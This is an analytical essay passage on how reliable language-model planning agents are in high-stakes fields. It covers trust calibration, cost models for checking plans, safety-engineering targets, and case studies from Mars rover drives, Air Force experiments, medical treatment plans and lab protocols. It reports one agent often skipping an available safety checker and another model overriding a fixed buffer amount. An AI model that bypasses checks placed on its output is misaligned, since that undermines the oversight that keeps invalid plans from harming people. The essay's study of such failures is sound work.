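The argument that failures erode trust assumes that users notice them, and often they don't. Users can easily misjudge an agent whose plans seem plausible but contain errors, as He and colleagues found. A hidden failure can even raise trust, because the user counts it as a success. Lee and See report that people whose only task was monitoring an automatic system caught nearly all its failures, but people with other tasks missed many, and the same was true of experienced pilots.

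Serious failures may be the most likely to stay hidden. Across the 23 kinds of failure that Mittal and colleagues studied, people expected the ones they rated more severe to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61). People also forget failures they have noticed. Thirteen of 16 participants had experienced excessive flattery from an agent, but nobody mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. Surveys and complaints will therefore miss some of the failures that ought to lower trust.

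When users do notice failures, trusting the agent less may be the right response. It depends on whether they become more selective or simply more suspicious. Suppose a share *v* of an agent's plans is valid, and a user trusts a share *t* of them without being able to tell good from bad. The share of plans on which the user's trust is calibrated is then

*vt* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *t*).

General suspicion improves calibration only when most plans are invalid. Suppose a user goes from trusting 90% of plans to trusting 70%, regardless of validity. If 80% of the plans are valid, calibrated trust (trusting valid plans and rejecting invalid ones) falls from 74% to 62%, because most of the additional plans the user rejects are valid. If only 30% are valid, it rises from 34% to 42%. Suspicion may still make sense when most plans are valid if accepting a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good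 one.

Distrust is more useful when it is selective. In the studies that Lee and See review, operators who knew about a fault in advance continued to rely on the faulty automation, presumably because they could allow for the fault. A user could likewise learn that an agent handles code well but often edits files it was told to leave alone, and check only for those edits. The developers who trust AI output when they can easily verify it already follow a similar rule. Agent developers who want to encourage such judgement should help users find out which plans are wrong. A better apology can raise trust without improving the plan, and Chen and colleagues suggest that letting users have a plan revised may do the same.

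## Fields where almost every plan must be valid

An agent that gets one trip in ten wrong can still be useful, because travellers can usually change or cancel a bad booking. The same error rate would be unacceptable for treatment plans or spacecraft commands, where some mistakes are permanent. Yet in December 2025 a Mars rover completed two drives that a language model had planned, after engineers had checked both routes. In fields like these, a planner's own success rate matters less than how many of its invalid plans get past the checks and how much harm they do.

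### When an unreliable planner is worth using

Let *w* be the cost of planning a task by hand, *q* the share of an agent's plans that are invalid, and *h* the average harm from carrying out an invalid plan. A valid plan saves *w*. An invalid plan saves nothing, because somebody still has to plan the task by hand, and it also causes the harm *h*. An unchecked agent therefore pays only if

(1 − *q*)*w* > *qh*, or equivalently *q* < *w* / (*w* + *h*).

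Now suppose that a person or program checks every plan at a cost of *c*, and misses a share *m* of the invalid ones. The average saving per plan becomes

(1 − *q*)*w* − *c* − *qmh*.

If the check misses nothing, the last term disappears, and checking is worthwhile only if *c* < (1 − *q*)*w*. The check must then take less time than planning by hand, and the worse the planner, the less time the check can take. A reviewer who has to work out the whole plan again to check it saves no time.

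The figures in this table are illustrative:

| | Trip with free cancellation | Treatment with irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning by hand (*w*) | $30 | $200 |
| Harm from an invalid plan (*h*) | $20 | $1,000,000 |
| An unchecked agent pays if the invalid share is below | 60% | 0.02% |
| Result per plan without a check, if 10% are invalid | saves $25 | loses $99,820 |
| Result per plan with a perfect check, if 10% are invalid | saves $22 (the check costs $5) | saves $130 (the check costs $50) |

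Checking every plan for the trip costs more than it saves. GPT-5.6 planned only 46.2% of feasible trips correctly in the test described earlier, but even it would be just good enough to use unchecked, as long as the traveller noticed each mistake while cancellation was still free.

For the treatment, the check has to be almost perfect. If it missed 1% of the invalid plans, the saving of $130 would become a loss of $870. To break even, it could miss at most 0.13%. If only 1% of the agent's plans were invalid, the check could miss about 1.5% of them. The quantity to control is the product *qm*, the share of all plans that are invalid and still get through.

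Without a check, fewer than 0.02% of the agent's plans would need to be invalid, and by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 15,000 trials with no invalid plans to show that. The harm *h* is usually the hardest number to estimate, because many invalid plans do no damage and money is a crude measure of injury or death.

### The targets that safety engineers set

The best-known target in safety engineering is less than one catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight hours. US rules for large aircraft, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require each such failure to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines that term in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) to mean that the failure is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type.

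The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how engineers arrived at the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure. Faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and engineers aimed for fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, which leaves 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so at the target rate a given catastrophic failure would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once.

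IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one before. For a function needed only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows failure between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and level 4 between 0.001% and 0.01%. For functions that work continuously, level 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

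Engineers do not expect a single part to meet the strictest of these targets alone. The aircraft rule also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophic one. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists design techniques such as backups, and states that one technique alone is seldom adequate. Two ordinary parts can meet such a target together. If the main part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and an independent backup has a 1 in 100,000 chance, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹. The IEC levels similarly apply to a complete safety function, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve working together.

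A target of no more than one invalid plan in a billion should therefore apply to the whole system, including the checks and any physical limits on what the equipment can do, rather than to the language model alone. If 1% of a model's plans are invalid and two independent checks each miss one invalid plan in 1,000, only one in 100 million of all plans is invalid and gets through.

This multiplication works only if the checks fail independently. Suppose both rely on the same description of the task, and one invalid plan in 1,000 comes from an error in that description. Both checks will pass that plan, so the share that gets through rises a thousandfold, to about 10⁻⁵. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying the assumptions and data behind such calculations. Justifying them would be difficult for a language model, because its results can change when a user rewords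 the request.

### Driving on Mars

A signal can take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time. The team plans a route, sends it, and sees the result later. A valid route takes the rover to its destination without letting it slide, tip over or get stuck, and its commands must work with the flight software. In 2009 the rover Spirit, following a route planned by people, got stuck in sand and never got out.

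The rover Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA. Neither JPL nor Anthropic names the version of Claude, but every version from that time now has a successor.

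Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude then studied images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Before sending anything to Mars, the engineers reviewed the route and ran the commands through a simulator that checked more than 500,000 variables and predicted the rover's position and possible hazards. The rover's own navigation system could still steer around obstacles between the waypoints.

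Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes to Claude's route before the rover followed it, so JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is fully true only of the first draft. Photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Better reasoning about the orbital images might not have made up for the missing photographs.

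Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often Claude plans a bad route. They are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, and they tested Claude together with the simulator and the engineers. They are better evidence that this arrangement can save work. The engineers estimate that it would halve the time they spend planning routes. The field built a strong check long before it had a language model, and the engineers already use the simulator every day for routes that people plan. Checking Claude's routes therefore adds little work, so *c* is small in the cost model.

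### Military courses of action

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and an in-house team had two weeks to build AI tools that help battle managers plan. The tools' output included "courses of action", sequences of actions meant to achieve the commander's goal. The Air Force called a good one "viable and tactically valid", but no published account explains how it decided which plans met that standard. The Air Force did not identify the companies or their models, and some of the tools may not use a language model.

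| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan responses to varied military problems |
| Speed of the AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Speed of people | 3 plans in 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Viable plans from AI | 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
| Viable plans from people | Not published | 48% |

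Reports of DASH 2 seem to conflict. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports his view that the errors were subtle and that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (The War Zone) includes his example of how a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. This is a failed precondition, because the weapon needs a clear view of the target.

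Both accounts can be true. A tool can be as accurate as people and still make many mistakes if people make many too, and in DASH 3 fewer than half of people's plans were viable. The release itself mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, a share that one change to the algorithm would have raised to more than 90%.

The speed of the tools makes that error rate harder to manage. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30% were invalid, each company would have produced at least 1,800 bad solutions, and a person reading all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. People can check a short list of the best options, but only if something else has already removed most of the invalid ones.

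The 97% figure comes from the DASH 3 experiment, as reported by Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It is the best tool's result, not the average, and Henley gives no figures for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworded the written briefings so that its software could use them. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

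The simulation did not fully include weather either. People added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools no longer made the kind of error General Claude described in September.

Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, only 67% of complete plans would be free of errors. The Air Force began linking several tools in May 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund saying the tools again sped up decisions, and Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, also reports faster work in the latest experiment. Neither article gives the share of plans that were viable, which is needed to tell whether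 errors build up from one tool to the next.

### Treatment plans

No validator can check an ordinary treatment plan, because nobody has a complete formal description of a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) relied on specialists' judgement instead. It used 100 cases based on doctors' real requests for specialist advice, plus 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the answer. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions for the harm that taking or omitting it would cause.

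By this standard, a good plan recommends the actions the patient needs and none that would do more harm than good. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a slower infusion with extra medication, which the researchers present as the weaker answer. Neither model is current. A nurse could carry out either plan, so a check for impossible steps would have passed both.

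The study's main comparison covered 20 language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before they answer. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the medical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's.

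These percentages measure errors, not actual injuries. The grading program, which was built on language models, was strict and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. But an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. Even with a generous allowance for strict grading, 2.9% is far above the 0.02% that the unchecked treatment planner in the cost model would need.

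Omissions are also hard for a reviewer to catch, because an incomplete plan looks like a complete one. A doctor who reads each recommendation and finds nothing wrong may still approve a plan that lacks a test the patient needs. To find the omission, the doctor has to work out independently what the plan should include, which takes longer.

A second model can do part of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that review by a model from another company raised plans' overall scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. One would expect this if different models make partly independent errors. But the gains depended on a strong final reviewer, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone.

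### Laboratory protocols

An invalid plan can ruin a laboratory instrument or just waste some chemicals. In a project run by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, invalid plans usually did very little harm. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5, which is no longer current, designed experiments to find cheaper ways to make a protein, and robots carried them out on plates with 384 small wells.

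Before a design reached the robots, a program checked that it used available ingredients in permitted amounts and included the necessary controls. OpenAI explains that this prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be performed by the robots. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

The team found basic flaws in two of the 480 plates the robots ran (0.4%). In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed amount of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which made the total volume too large. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5 had wrongly converted nanolitres to microlitres, so the only ingredients it added to the wells were two sugars, and the wells produced no protein.

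Such a low error rate is encouraging, but much of it is due to the check and the limited scope of GPT-5's task. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, so GPT-5 chose only what went into each well. A flawed plate also cost little compared with the project's gain, a 40% reduction in the cost of making the protein. This laboratory could have tolerated a much higher error rate, so its work did not require almost every plan to be valid.

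Other equipment is easier to damage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioProAgent*, tested agents that write commands for 22 laboratory instruments, all in simulation. Their own system, BioProAgent, has to pass its commands through a program that knows each instrument's limits. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash, which now has successors:

| Method | Compliance with physical limits | Correct parameters |
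|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 99.6% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary step-by-step agent | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

The ordinary agent had access to the same checking program but often did not call it. A check is evidently much less useful when the agent can skip it than when the surrounding software enforces it.

Staying within physical limits is not enough. The direct prompt produced simple, cautious commands that hardly ever broke a rule but usually contained the wrong values, so the experiment would have run and failed. BioProAgent also got about four in ten parameters wrong. In one example, a command set a centrifuge to spin at 25,000 times the force of gravity, above the rotor's limit of 15,000, and BioProAgent lowered the speed to the limit. This protects the rotor, but a biologist would still have to judge whether the slower spin separates the sample.

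*LabEvolver* (2026) describes a similar gate for a robot arm. Before each action, the gate checks that the request is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment, and is physically feasible. For instance, it would stop the arm from picking up a pH meter while still holding a test tube.

Checking whether a protocol will answer the scientific question is harder. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols for their own experiments, and asked nine models to make the same changes. Claude Opus 5, a recent model that now has a successor, earned 59.2% of the available points, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Partly correct answers earned credit, so these figures are not the percentages of protocols that were valid. But they suggest that rules about volumes and speeds would catch only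 some of these models' errors.

### Comparing agents with human planners

The cost model so far has assumed that people never write invalid plans. Suppose instead that a share *r* of hand-made plans is invalid and does the same average harm. An unchecked agent then pays if

*q* < *r* + *w* / (*w* + *h*).

In the treatment example, the agent's invalid share had to be below 0.02%. If 1% of doctors' plans are also invalid, the limit rises to 1.02%. When the possible harm is very large, the last term is close to zero, and the decision depends on whether the agent fails less often than the person. This is a serious argument in favour of agents, because nobody should reject them merely for being imperfect. The argument requires a fair measurement of *r*, though, and an agent whose errors do twice as much harm as a person's would need to make about half as many.

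The Air Force deliberately gave the people in DASH 3 unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved areas such as space and the sea. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work without their usual classified networks and data. The AI tools had the same material, but forgetting and stress did not affect them. People would probably produce more than 48% viable plans in work they know, so the experiment is better evidence about sudden, unfamiliar crises than about routine planning.

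Wu and colleagues made a more careful comparison by randomly assigning the conditions under which 101 US doctors wrote plans for six cases each. The doctors worked on two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They wrote better plans when they had access to AI, although some did not use it. But even those who did scored lower than the leading models did alone, because they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made.

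The scoring may favour the models because it rewards complete written plans, and a busy doctor may not write down every piece of routine advice. But the doctors also had good ideas that GPT-5.4 missed. When the researchers added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the doctors' plans, the combined plans scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations alone. This supports using the model to look for omissions in a doctor's plan.

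There is less evidence for laboratories. *LabCompiler* (2026) tests protocol-correcting software on real mistakes that experts found in protocols from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. People clearly write invalid protocols too, but the collection cannot show how often, because the researchers selected protocols that contained errors.

Comparing the two error rates is also misleading if the person's plans are checked and the agent's are not. Rover drivers' commands go through the simulator whoever planned the route. Suppose 1% of people's plans are invalid and a check misses 1% of those, so one plan in 10,000 is invalid and gets through. If only 0.1% of an agent's plans were invalid but nothing checked them, one in 1,000 would get through, so failures would be ten times as common even though the agent plans ten times as reliably as people do.
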